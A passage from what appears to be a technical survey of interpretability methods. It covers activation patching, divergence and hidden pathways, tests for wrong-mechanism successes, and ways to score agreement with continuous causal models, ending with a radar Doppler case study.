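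Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of how the real quantities affect one another. Height may influence weight in people, but a researcher can still give the model any combination of the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to interventional attribution because it evaluates the model at points outside the data's support and so gives implausibly large credit to highly correlated inputs.

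Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, so that ranking would be more useful to someone refused a loan. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 because it also gave attribution to informative genes that the model didn't use.

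By this reasoning, a researcher who wants to know whether a network uses a quantity needs to ask the interventional question. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index as an input, but conditional attribution still gave the index credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. An interpretability study that made the same mistake would report that a network uses a variable it does not use.

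The interventional version still has to be evaluated at plausible inputs, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes restricting it to the region where the data lie. The conditional version mostly avoids implausible inputs but needs an estimate of how the inputs depend on one another, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. With ten inputs there are 1,024 possible sets of revealed inputs, each with its own conditional distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation in estimating these distributions. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, favours the conditional version for measuring which inputs are informative, but considers the dispute between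 the two versions unsettled because they measure different things.

### Noise and token replacement

Researchers studying language models faced a similar choice in early work. Some added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's key words, then patched in activations from the undisturbed prompt to see which ones restored the answer. Others replaced the key words with similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods, using noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

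On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, results with noise suggested that recall was concentrated around layer 16. With token replacement, this peak almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers were patched together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result.

They found a possible reason in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. Certain attention heads copy the recipient's name into the answer. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. After token replacement, they behaved the same way with the names' roles switched, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally guide them fully recovered the answer after token replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1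 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They recommend replacing tokens where possible and using noise when no similar word of the same length exists. More recent studies, such as *MIB* and the one by Sasaki and colleagues, commonly use real prompts as sources.

For continuous variables, neither adding noise nor replacing a single value guarantees a plausible input. Suppose a series gives positions every 0.1 seconds, and a researcher adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m to each position. The speeds calculated from successive positions then have errors with a standard deviation of 1.4 m/s, which is about walking speed. Replacing one number in a prompt can produce an implausible combination, such as "He is 1.95 m tall and weighs 45 kg."

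### Matching, rejection and generation

*Matching* searches the data for a real input that has the new value and otherwise resembles the base. This guarantees that the source exists, but good matches become scarce as the number of variables grows. Suppose a million examples are spread evenly over the range of every variable, and a match must fall within a window covering one-tenth of each range. About 1,000 examples qualify with three variables, about one with six, and usually none with ten. Real data cluster, so matches are more common in dense regions and even rarer elsewhere. When no good match exists, the researcher has to accept a worse one, like the person in the dose example who was 23 kg heavier than the base.

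*Rejection* constructs inputs freely and discards those with too little data nearby. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of it for counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change to an input that would alter a model's decision. In a two-variable example, the smallest change led to an implausible point. Requiring the model to be confident did not prevent this, because a model can be confident where it has no data.

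The method therefore estimates confidence from nearby examples that the model was not trained on. For each candidate point, it produces the set of classes it cannot rule out, and accepts the point only if the desired class is the only one in the set. If a point has no neighbours, the method cannot rule out any class and rejects the point. The formula implies a minimum number of neighbours. At the 2% error rate in the paper's example, the method always rejects a point with fewer than 49.

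This check takes a lot of computation because the optimiser has to recalculate the confidence threshold for each candidate. Bilkhoo and colleagues found it impractical for large sets of examples and developed a faster version that divides the input space into neighbourhoods in advance.

Rejecting implausible inputs can also distort a response curve. At 1.95 m, only base inputs for heavy patients remain, while at 1.55 m most of those remaining are for light patients. The average recommended dose would then rise with height because of this difference in weight, even though the network ignores height. To avoid this, the researcher can measure the change in dose within each base input and compare two heights only on base inputs that are plausible at both.

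A *generative model* can instead produce a new, realistic input that keeps the base's other characteristics. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this for measurements of gene activity in single cells. Its model encodes a cell as a set of named concepts, which can be continuous (such as a drug dose), and the remaining factors. The researcher changes one concept, keeps the remaining factors, and decodes the result into a new pattern of gene activity.

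In the height example, such a model might encode a person's weight relative to the average for their height. If the average is 55 kg at 1.55 m and 92 kg at 1.95 m, a person 10 kg below average would go from 45 kg to 82 kg when their height is changed from 1.55 m to 1.95 m. The result is plausible and still specific to that person. But because weight changes along with height, a different dose would not show that the network uses height.

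The method also assumes that the remaining factors are independent of the concepts. If sicker patients received higher doses, the model could confuse the effects of illness with those of the drug. Training penalises covariance between the factors and the concepts, which discourages linear relationships but can miss nonlinear ones. Andersson and colleagues could check individual edits only in simulated data, where they knew the true counterfactuals. On real data, they had to compare whole populations of cells.

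Generated text has similar problems. Feldman and colleagues steer a language model to write versions of a text with more or less of a feature, but they call the results "quasi-counterfactuals" because steering usually changes related features too. They measure how strongly the feature appears in each version instead of assuming the requested change occurred, then adjust for other differences.

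## When does an edited activation give a misleading result?

A patch can create an activation that no natural input produces, even when the base and the source are both real inputs. The patch combines part of one activation with part of another, and later layers may respond to the combination in a way they never respond to natural activations. Researchers call this departure from the natural distribution *divergence*. Some divergence doesn't affect the result, but some causes the network to produce the predicted output through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

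### Joining two natural activations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and three colleagues, contains a short proof that patching can cause divergence. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The source lies on the edge at c + (r, 0), and the base lies on the edge at c + (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

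√(r² + r²) = 1.41r

so the patched activation lies outside the disc. More generally, it does so whenever u₁² + v₂² > r², where u₁ is the source's offset from the centre in the first coordinate and v₂ is the base's offset in the second. If natural activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of random pairs meet this condition. If they lie only on the rim, like the wind directions in the earlier example, almost every patch of one coordinate misses the circle.

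Some sets of activations avoid this problem because patching never produces an activation outside them. Such a set must contain every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. We can build any such combination by starting from an activation with the right first coordinate, patching in the second coordinate from an activation that has it, and so on. Each patch stays in the set, so the final combination is in it too. Among convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this requirement. A rectangular grid of separate points also meets it.

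In DAS, the axes are the learned directions, so the box must align with them. This is the positivity condition for inputs, applied to activations. The values available for one coordinate must not depend on the value of another.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tested the difference-of-means edit (also called mean-difference patching) and the replacement of activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They tested Boundless DAS in Alpaca on the price task described earlier. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not by itself invalidate the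 methods or the claims based on them.

### Divergence that later layers ignore

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the computation under study. Suppose the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W. If Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

so adding v has no effect on the product, however unusual h + v is. The same idea applies to all the later layers together: a change is harmless to a claim about their overall behaviour if it never alters their output.

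Correlated variables can also produce harmless divergence. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, but its size tends to rise with another variable. A swap may pair a small positive value of the coordinate with a high value of the other variable, which never happens naturally. The output stays the same because the sign is still positive. This kind of divergence is less likely to be harmless when a variable is continuous, because later layers use its size as well as its sign.

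Whether divergence makes a result misleading depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the final output can still disturb intermediate steps, so it could mislead a researcher studying one of those steps.

### Pathways that natural inputs never use

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. One of their examples has three units, each of which returns 0 if its formula gives a negative number:

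unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5  
unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5  
unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than 0, and otherwise "B". Each class has two natural activations. The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
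| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, as predicted. But the edit to B1 works only through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting an edited activation onto the nearest mixture of natural activations from the intended class. For the edited B1, this turns off unit 3 and the answer returns to B, which they take to confirm that divergence caused the effect. But the nearest mixture is the average of A1 and A2, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network doesn't classify that as A either. The edited B2 projects to the same point, so that edit also loses its effect, even though it worked through unit 1, which A1 uses. The loss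 of an effect after projection therefore doesn't prove that the edit used a hidden pathway.

A hidden pathway can also respond smoothly. In another of their examples, the output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2

and h₁ always equals h₂ in natural activations, so the two cancel. Patching h₂ from the source (3, 3, −1, −1) into the base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, the same as the source's. Setting h₂ to a series of values would give a perfectly straight response curve with slope −1, although h₂ has no net effect on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but the example shows that a straight response curve is not proof of a natural mechanism.

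An edit may also seem harmless in the contexts tested but change the output in others. In one constructed network, a separate context signal changes the answer only when it exceeds 1.25, but an edit lowers this threshold to 0.75. A researcher who tests only signals below 0.75 would miss the change. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing each intervention in several contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

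### Penalising divergence during training

To reduce divergence in DAS, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to its training objective. For each swap, they work out which values the variables should have afterwards and average natural activations that have those values. If h′ is the edited activation and m this average, the penalty is

½|h′ − m|² − ½ cos(h′, m)

so it falls as the edited activation moves closer to the average in position and direction. A weight ε determines how much the penalty counts relative to the usual DAS loss.

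In the Alpaca price task, exact matches were rare because the prices vary continuously, so for each swap the researchers generated an input with the required values. Small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tested a modified penalty, applied only to the directions that hold each variable, in a small network with ten classes. Training with the usual loss alone gave a distance of 0.032 along those directions and 99.7% accuracy, while training with the penalty alone gave 0.007 and 99.9%. The penalty also improved accuracy when they learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points lower for each extra 0.01 of distance.

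The penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or pernicious, and Grant and colleagues warn that hidden pathways can remain even when the distance is smaller. Its target is also an average of natural activations, which can itself be unnatural, as the average of A1 and A2 shows.

### The dispute over patched subspaces

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion", in which patching a subspace gives the right answer through a dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, published a reply in 2024. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), the reply disputed how common the problem is in practice.

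To illustrate the illusion, suppose an activation has two coordinates, p and q. Coordinate p follows the variable, but later layers ignore it and use only q, which is 0 for all natural inputs. Let the base be (p, q) = (−1, 0) and the source be (1, 0). Swapping either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore p and q is 0 in both activations. But DAS can learn the diagonal direction, along which p and q increase together. Swapping the position along this direction moves the base by (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the output changes because q is now 1. The patch succeeds even though the network uses neither coordinate to process the variable.

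Liu and Chen also cite the reply in noting that the real signal for a variable may extend beyond a few leading directions. In that case, a patch can succeed in an unexpected subspace without using a hidden pathway. In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so it is hard to tell how often the illusion occurs.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

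In September 2026, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to trained models so they could determine exactly when an intervention uses one. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, it continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

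Each planted unit reads the input x to a later layer and computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where u is a chosen direction. The researchers set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit returns 0 on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit becomes active and can change the answer. They planted 24 units at a time and compared four designs:

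- New units that directly affect the output.
- Units that drive one existing neuron.
- Units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- Units that drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

In the first three designs, at least one unit or neuron can leave its natural range, which makes the pathway easier to detect. The fourth design, called *in-range*, removes that clue by keeping all units and neurons within their natural ranges.

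After each successful intervention, they switched the planted units off. If the answer then reverted, the success had depended on the wrong mechanism.

### Distance at the edited site

A natural way to look for trouble is to measure how far an edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested several such measures, along with tests that examine what happens in later layers. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. A perfect measure scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range of average scores across the four models and two tasks:

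| Measure | First three designs | In-range design |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from the plane through nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of adding the unnatural part to natural activations | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
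| Projecting later activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The two simple distances often scored below 0.5, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. The distances were better at detecting pathway use among all interventions, successful or not, where their average scores were all above 0.5. But researchers who report successful interventions as evidence need to know which successes are genuine.

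### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, measures whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. First, they record the range of each later neuron over natural prompts that lead to the same answer, excluding the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention and force every neuron to stay within its range. If D is the model's score for its answer minus its score for the alternative, the test gives

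(D − D after clamping) / typical D on natural prompts

with negative results counted as 0. Suppose an intervention produces D = 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical value is 3. The result is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so the decision lost as much support as a typical natural decision has. Harmless divergence gives 0, because it causes no change in later neurons for clamping to undo.

Clamping worked well for the first three designs, but Liu and Chen treat those results only as a check that the method works as intended. For newly added units, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how they defined the correct answer.

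The in-range design remains unsolved. Clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models because no neuron had left its range. Projecting later activations onto a plane through nearby natural activations, then clamping them, raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On the pronoun task, this method scored 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen, which is no better than guessing.

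DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with pathways from the first three designs, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mostly on those pathways. They then prevented DAS from using the direction learned in the unmodified model and the 32 leading components of the activations. It still sometimes succeeded on the pronoun task, mostly through planted pathways. High interchange intervention accuracy in these models was therefore poor evidence about their natural mechanism.

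In GPT-2 on the pronoun task, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of DAS's successes that depended mainly on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS could not use the main natural directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended mainly on the planted pathways.

### What unmodified models showed

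Planting a pathway shows whether a test can detect it, but not how often such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the original models and counted successes with a result above 1. For patching whole activations, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, the rate was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

Restricted DAS gave similar results in Pythia-6.9B. When the researchers excluded only the learned direction and the leading component, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, with no result above 1. They consider this consistent with a real signal that extends beyond the excluded directions, which is the possibility they associate with Wu and colleagues' reply.

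Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four components excluded, about 30% of restricted DAS successes on the verb task had a result above 1, as did 12% to 14% on the pronoun task. All of the results above 1 came from edits at the final token. Liu and Chen call these candidates for the wrong mechanism, because later layers can compensate for clamping in ways that distort the result.

The low rates elsewhere don't settle the earlier dispute, because the same threshold can miss successes that come from the wrong mechanism. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of these successes from the first three designs but at most 2.6% from the in-range design. A model could pass while relying on neuron values that are ordinary individually but unnatural in combination.

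### From binary to continuous variables

The benchmark's variables are binary (singular or plural, male or female), so applying its findings to continuous variables is an inference. The basic problem should still apply, since editing a speed can activate a hidden pathway as easily as editing grammatical number. The clamping test needs more adaptation. It compares an intervention with natural runs that give the same answer, so for a numeric output the researcher would have to choose how close two outputs must be to count as the same.

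If the window of runs used for comparison is too wide, the check can miss the problem. On the wind circle, each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 over all directions, so the centre, (0, 0), is within both ranges even though no natural activation lies there. If the target is 90°, where natural activations lie near (0, 1), comparing only with runs near 90° would show that the centre's second coordinate is too low. A narrower window makes the test more sensitive but leaves fewer natural runs for estimating the ranges.

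### A distance threshold in many dimensions

Some software already flags edited activations by distance. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a library for studying reward models, the networks that score responses when developers train language models on human preferences. It fits a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ to natural activations, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a:

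D = √[(a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)]

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. By default, the library flags any activation with D above 2.

This threshold makes sense in one dimension but not in thousands. If natural activations follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, D² is the sum of d squared standard normal variables, each with an average of 1. So D² averages d, and a typical natural activation lies about √d from the mean:

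| Dimensions | √d | Share of natural activations with D above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 64 | practically all |

The reward models that Nadaf tests have 4,096-dimensional activations. Under the stated formula, a threshold of 2 is far too low for them, even though real activations aren't exactly normal and the distances also depend on how the researcher estimates the covariance. A better threshold would come from natural activations held out from fitting μ and Σ, such as the distance that only 1% of them exceed.

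The library then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between two responses, and harmless otherwise. If the library flags nearly every patch, this rule labels nearly every patch with a large effect pernicious. A patch that moves a variable the model uses should also have a large effect, so the rule would cast doubt on the results that matter most. Liu and Chen's results suggest that even with a corrected threshold, distance at the edited site would not reliably identify patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism.

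### Choosing a better ablation value

Researchers who only want to know whether a component matters, not what happens at a particular value, can choose a replacement that disrupts the model as little as possible. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm performance. *Deletion* removes information the model needs, while *spoofing* inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the network. An ablation should measure the harm from deletion, but the usual methods also cause spoofing.

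Suppose a component's value is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and later layers use only its square. The square is always 9, so the component gives them no information about the input. Replacing the value with its average, 0, changes the square to 0 and may badly distort the output, while replacing it with 3 leaves the output unchanged.

Optimal ablation replaces an activation with a constant, a*, chosen to minimise the average difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's. No replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller average difference. A random replacement gives the average of the differences that its possible values would each give as constants, and none of those is smaller than the difference a* gives.

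Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as replacing the value with zero, 33% as much as using the average, and 18% as much as using a value from a random input. Most of the effect measured with the usual ablations was therefore spoofing.

Optimal ablation finds the constant a* by gradient descent, starting from the average activation. *MIB* uses a similar procedure to search for important components, but it minimises the error on the task instead of the difference from the original model's predictions. Neither procedure guarantees a natural activation, because both choose the constant for its effect on the output. Optimal ablation also tests only one value, so it can show that a network needs a continuous variable, but not how the output changes with that variable's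 value.

### Returning an edited activation to the natural distribution

Another approach is to make the intended edit, then move the result towards the natural distribution. Moving along a fitted curve does this for one variable. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead trained diffusion models on a billion activations from Llama models. A diffusion model learns what natural examples look like by learning to remove noise from them.

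To correct an edited activation z, they first rescale it and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

The method adds noise to the edited activation at t = 0.5, and the diffusion model then removes it in 20 steps. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit.

To check the generative model itself, they compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones, using a distance based on the means and covariances of the two sets. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, their best generative model scored 0.53, against 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and 0.22 for two sets of real activations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the corresponding scores were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60.

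They then steered the larger model along 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder and used a language model to rate the resulting text. With the correction, the text expressed the intended concept more strongly at the same fluency. This suggests that divergence had caused part of the earlier loss of quality.

For a continuous variable, the diffusion model's correction could change the value the researcher just set. If an edit sets a speed to 40 m/s and the correction moves it to 37 m/s, the researcher would plot the output against the wrong speed. Luo and colleagues rated how well concepts survived, but those ratings don't measure a numeric value. After the correction, a researcher could read the variable again with a probe not used in the edit and plot the output against the new value.

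The diffusion model also processes each token's activation separately, so it can make an activation plausible for some text without making it plausible for this prompt. Since the correction happens at the edited site, more fluent output does not show that later layers used their normal mechanism.

### Why small steps help

Researchers can change a continuous variable by a small amount, which they cannot do with a binary one. Small changes reduce several sources of error, including *interaction effects*, the part of a patch's effect that depends on the rest of the network's state.

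The earlier causal model, in which the output is V × c, shows how they arise. Raising V from 3 to 7 adds 8 to the output with the base's c of 2, but 20 with the source's c of 5. The interaction is the difference, 12, which is also the change in V times the change in c, 4 × 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If δ_M is the change in the patched component and δ_B the change in the information that bypasses it, then

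|interaction| ≤ |δ_M| × |δ_B| × (maximum curvature of the later layers)

The interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly over the relevant region. In GPT-2 small, gradually moving the activations of six attention heads towards their values on another prompt made the interaction grow roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The similarity of the prompts also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their patching effect in each direction and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for grammatical number, where the prompts differed in one word, but only 0.51 for a task in which unrelated names replaced the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the name task was 0.15.

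Shrinking only the change in V reduces the interaction and the effect by the same proportion. If V rises from 3 to 4 while c still differs by 3 between the source and the base, the interaction is 3 and the effect in the base run is 2, the same ratio as 12 to 8. If the source's c is also closer to the base's, at 2.75, the interaction falls to 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 while the effect stays at 2. The best sources for small steps are therefore inputs that also resemble the base in everything other than V.

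Small steps also keep straight edits closer to a curved set of activations, as in the wind circle example. To cover a wide range, the researcher can take many short steps from different bases instead of one long step. However, short steps do not rule out hidden pathways. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, many of the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism stayed unusually close to natural activations, so the researcher still needs to test what the later layers do with a small step.

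## How is agreement with a continuous causal model scored?

A network's response curve rarely matches a causal model's predictions exactly, so the researcher has to decide which differences matter and how to combine the results for many values into one score. Under some choices, a network that doesn't follow the hypothesised law can still get a high or even perfect score.

### Two tests of consistency

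*Counterfactual consistency* is agreement between the network's outputs under intervention and the causal model's predictions for the same interventions. We can check it with two tests.

The first is to set a variable to the value it already has, which should change nothing. In the earlier network that computes (a + b) × c, the base input a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 makes V = 3, so setting V to 3 should leave the output at 6. An ordinary patch passes this test automatically, because it replaces an activation with itself. An edit that rebuilds the activation, for example from 50 principal components, may fail. If setting V to 3 gives 6.4, the editing method has introduced an error of 0.4, and the researcher can't attribute a similar error at V = 7 to the network.

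Passing this test does not show whether V exists inside the network. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and source are always the same input, interchange intervention accuracy equals ordinary task accuracy.

The second test makes the same intervention on the network and on the causal model, then compares the results. Setting V to 7 in the base run should give 14. In general, the researcher intervenes on the network and translates the resulting activations into the causal model's variables, then separately translates the intervention itself and runs the causal model with it. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls the mismatch between the two results the *abstraction error*.

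*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also sets separate requirements for agreement with and without intervention. Without intervention, the network's hidden values must be enough to infer all of the causal model's. With intervention, the two routes must lead to the same result.

### Exact abstraction and interchange abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues write the second test as

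τ(network's state under intervention I) = causal model's state under intervention ω(I)

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The causal model is an *exact transformation* of the network if this equation holds for every intervention in a chosen set. An output of 13.99 instead of 14 is enough to break it. So is limited precision. If a network stores speeds of 5.51 and 5.54 m/s as the same activation, no translation can recover both.

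The strength of the claim depends on which interventions are in the set. Sutter and colleagues call an abstraction *strong* if the set allows any intervention on the causal model. For a continuous V, that would include V = 25 even if no input makes V larger than 20. The network would need an internal state that corresponds to 25 and would have to respond correctly to it.

*Interchange abstraction* requires agreement only on values that the network itself produces for some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) describes interchange interventions as weaker than interventions that set a variable directly. In the version by Geiger and colleagues, the translation from activations to V is undefined for any activation that no input produces, so the hypothesis does not cover V = 25 or activations off the natural curve.

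This restriction applies to each variable separately, so it doesn't rule out the unnatural combinations described earlier. In the puzzle with 81 inputs, Geiger and colleagues also take the values of two intermediate variables from two different source inputs, which gives 81³ = 531,441 cases.

Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy doesn't establish abstraction in the general sense, partly because intermediate variables can disagree with the causal model while the outputs match (*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, 2026). The paper also notes that an abstraction may leave out parts of the network. Existing scores usually don't test whether the parts the researcher chose to leave out have any effect.

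### Mean error, worst error, explained variance and slope

For approximate agreement, Geiger and colleagues replace the equation with a statistic that summarises a chosen measure of distance between the two states over many interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where the measure is 1 for a matching output and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calls this accuracy a graded measure of faithfulness, but only the average is graded, since each comparison either passes or fails.

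The score can depend heavily on which statistic summarizes the error, as an example from Geiger and colleagues shows. In it, a causal model rounds two numbers down to multiples of 10 before adding them. For 17 + 25, it gives 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The error is 10 when the units digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and 0 otherwise. They calculate a mean error of 4.5, but the maximum error is 10 and the median is 0.

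Some definitions use the worst case instead of the mean. Geiger and colleagues cite one by Beckers and colleagues that takes the largest distance over all interventions. For a continuous variable, an experiment can find only the largest error among the values it tests.

Two other common scores are explained variance and slope. Explained variance compares the squared errors with the spread of the law's own predictions:

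1 − Σ(network − law)² / Σ(law − mean of law)²

The slope comes from fitting a straight line to the network's responses against the law's. Suppose the law predicts −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 at five settings. Four faulty networks would get these scores:

| Network's responses | Fault | Mean error | Worst error | Explained variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | Saturates at ±0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
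| −0.7, −0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 | Always 0.3 too high | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 1 |
| −1, −0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 1 | Wrong only in the middle | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |
| −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 20% too weak | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.8 |

The first three have almost the same explained variance, although their faults are quite different. The slope does not reveal the second or third fault at all. The third stands out on worst error but has the second-lowest mean error.

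Explained variance also depends on the range of settings tested, so a score means little without that range. The saturating network matches the law exactly on the middle three settings and scores 1 there, but it scores 0.8 on all five. The score of the network that is always 0.3 too high rises instead, from 0.46 on the middle three settings to 0.82 on all five, because the law's predictions vary more over the wider range and the same error is a smaller fraction of their variance.

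### A radar law inside a transformer

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, apply an explained-variance score to a continuous physical law. Their paper, from a workshop in July 2026, aims to replace scattered discrete pairs with a whole family of continuous counterfactuals. The law describes the Doppler effect in radar. When a radar wave reflects off a moving object, its frequency shifts by

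f = 2v/λ

where λ is the wavelength and v is the *radial velocity*, the speed at which the object moves towards or away from the radar. With a wavelength of 5 cm, a radial velocity of 1 m/s gives a shift of 40 Hz. Sideways motion gives almost none.

The network is a transformer with 3.2 million parameters. It takes 256 frames of motion capture, which record the positions of 53 reflective markers on a walking person, and outputs the radar spectrum for the same interval, meaning the strength of the reflection at each frequency. One transformer layer relates the markers to one another, and a second relates the frames. The training data contain neither velocities nor Doppler frequencies as separate quantities, so the network would have to derive them from positions and spectra. The people in the training recordings walked in fixed directions, while Chen and colleagues ran their tests on held-out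 recordings of random walks.

The law takes velocities and returns frequencies, but the network takes positions and returns spectra. To compare them, Chen and colleagues define mappings that they call *bridges*:

- The input bridge calculates each marker's distance from the radar in successive frames, and from this its radial velocity.
- The output bridge for the network reduces its spectrum to one number, the *Doppler centroid*, which is the average frequency weighted by power. If the reflection has power 3 at 20 Hz and power 1 at 60 Hz, the centroid is 30 Hz.
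- The output bridge for the law averages the frequencies it predicts for the 53 markers. It weights each marker by the share of the body's surface it represents, as a rough guide to how strongly that part reflects radar.

### Changing the speed of a recorded walk

To vary velocity, Chen and colleagues multiply every marker's radial velocity by the same factor α. This requires a new series of positions. They split each marker's movement between frames into a radial part and a sideways part, then rebuild the path from the same starting point:

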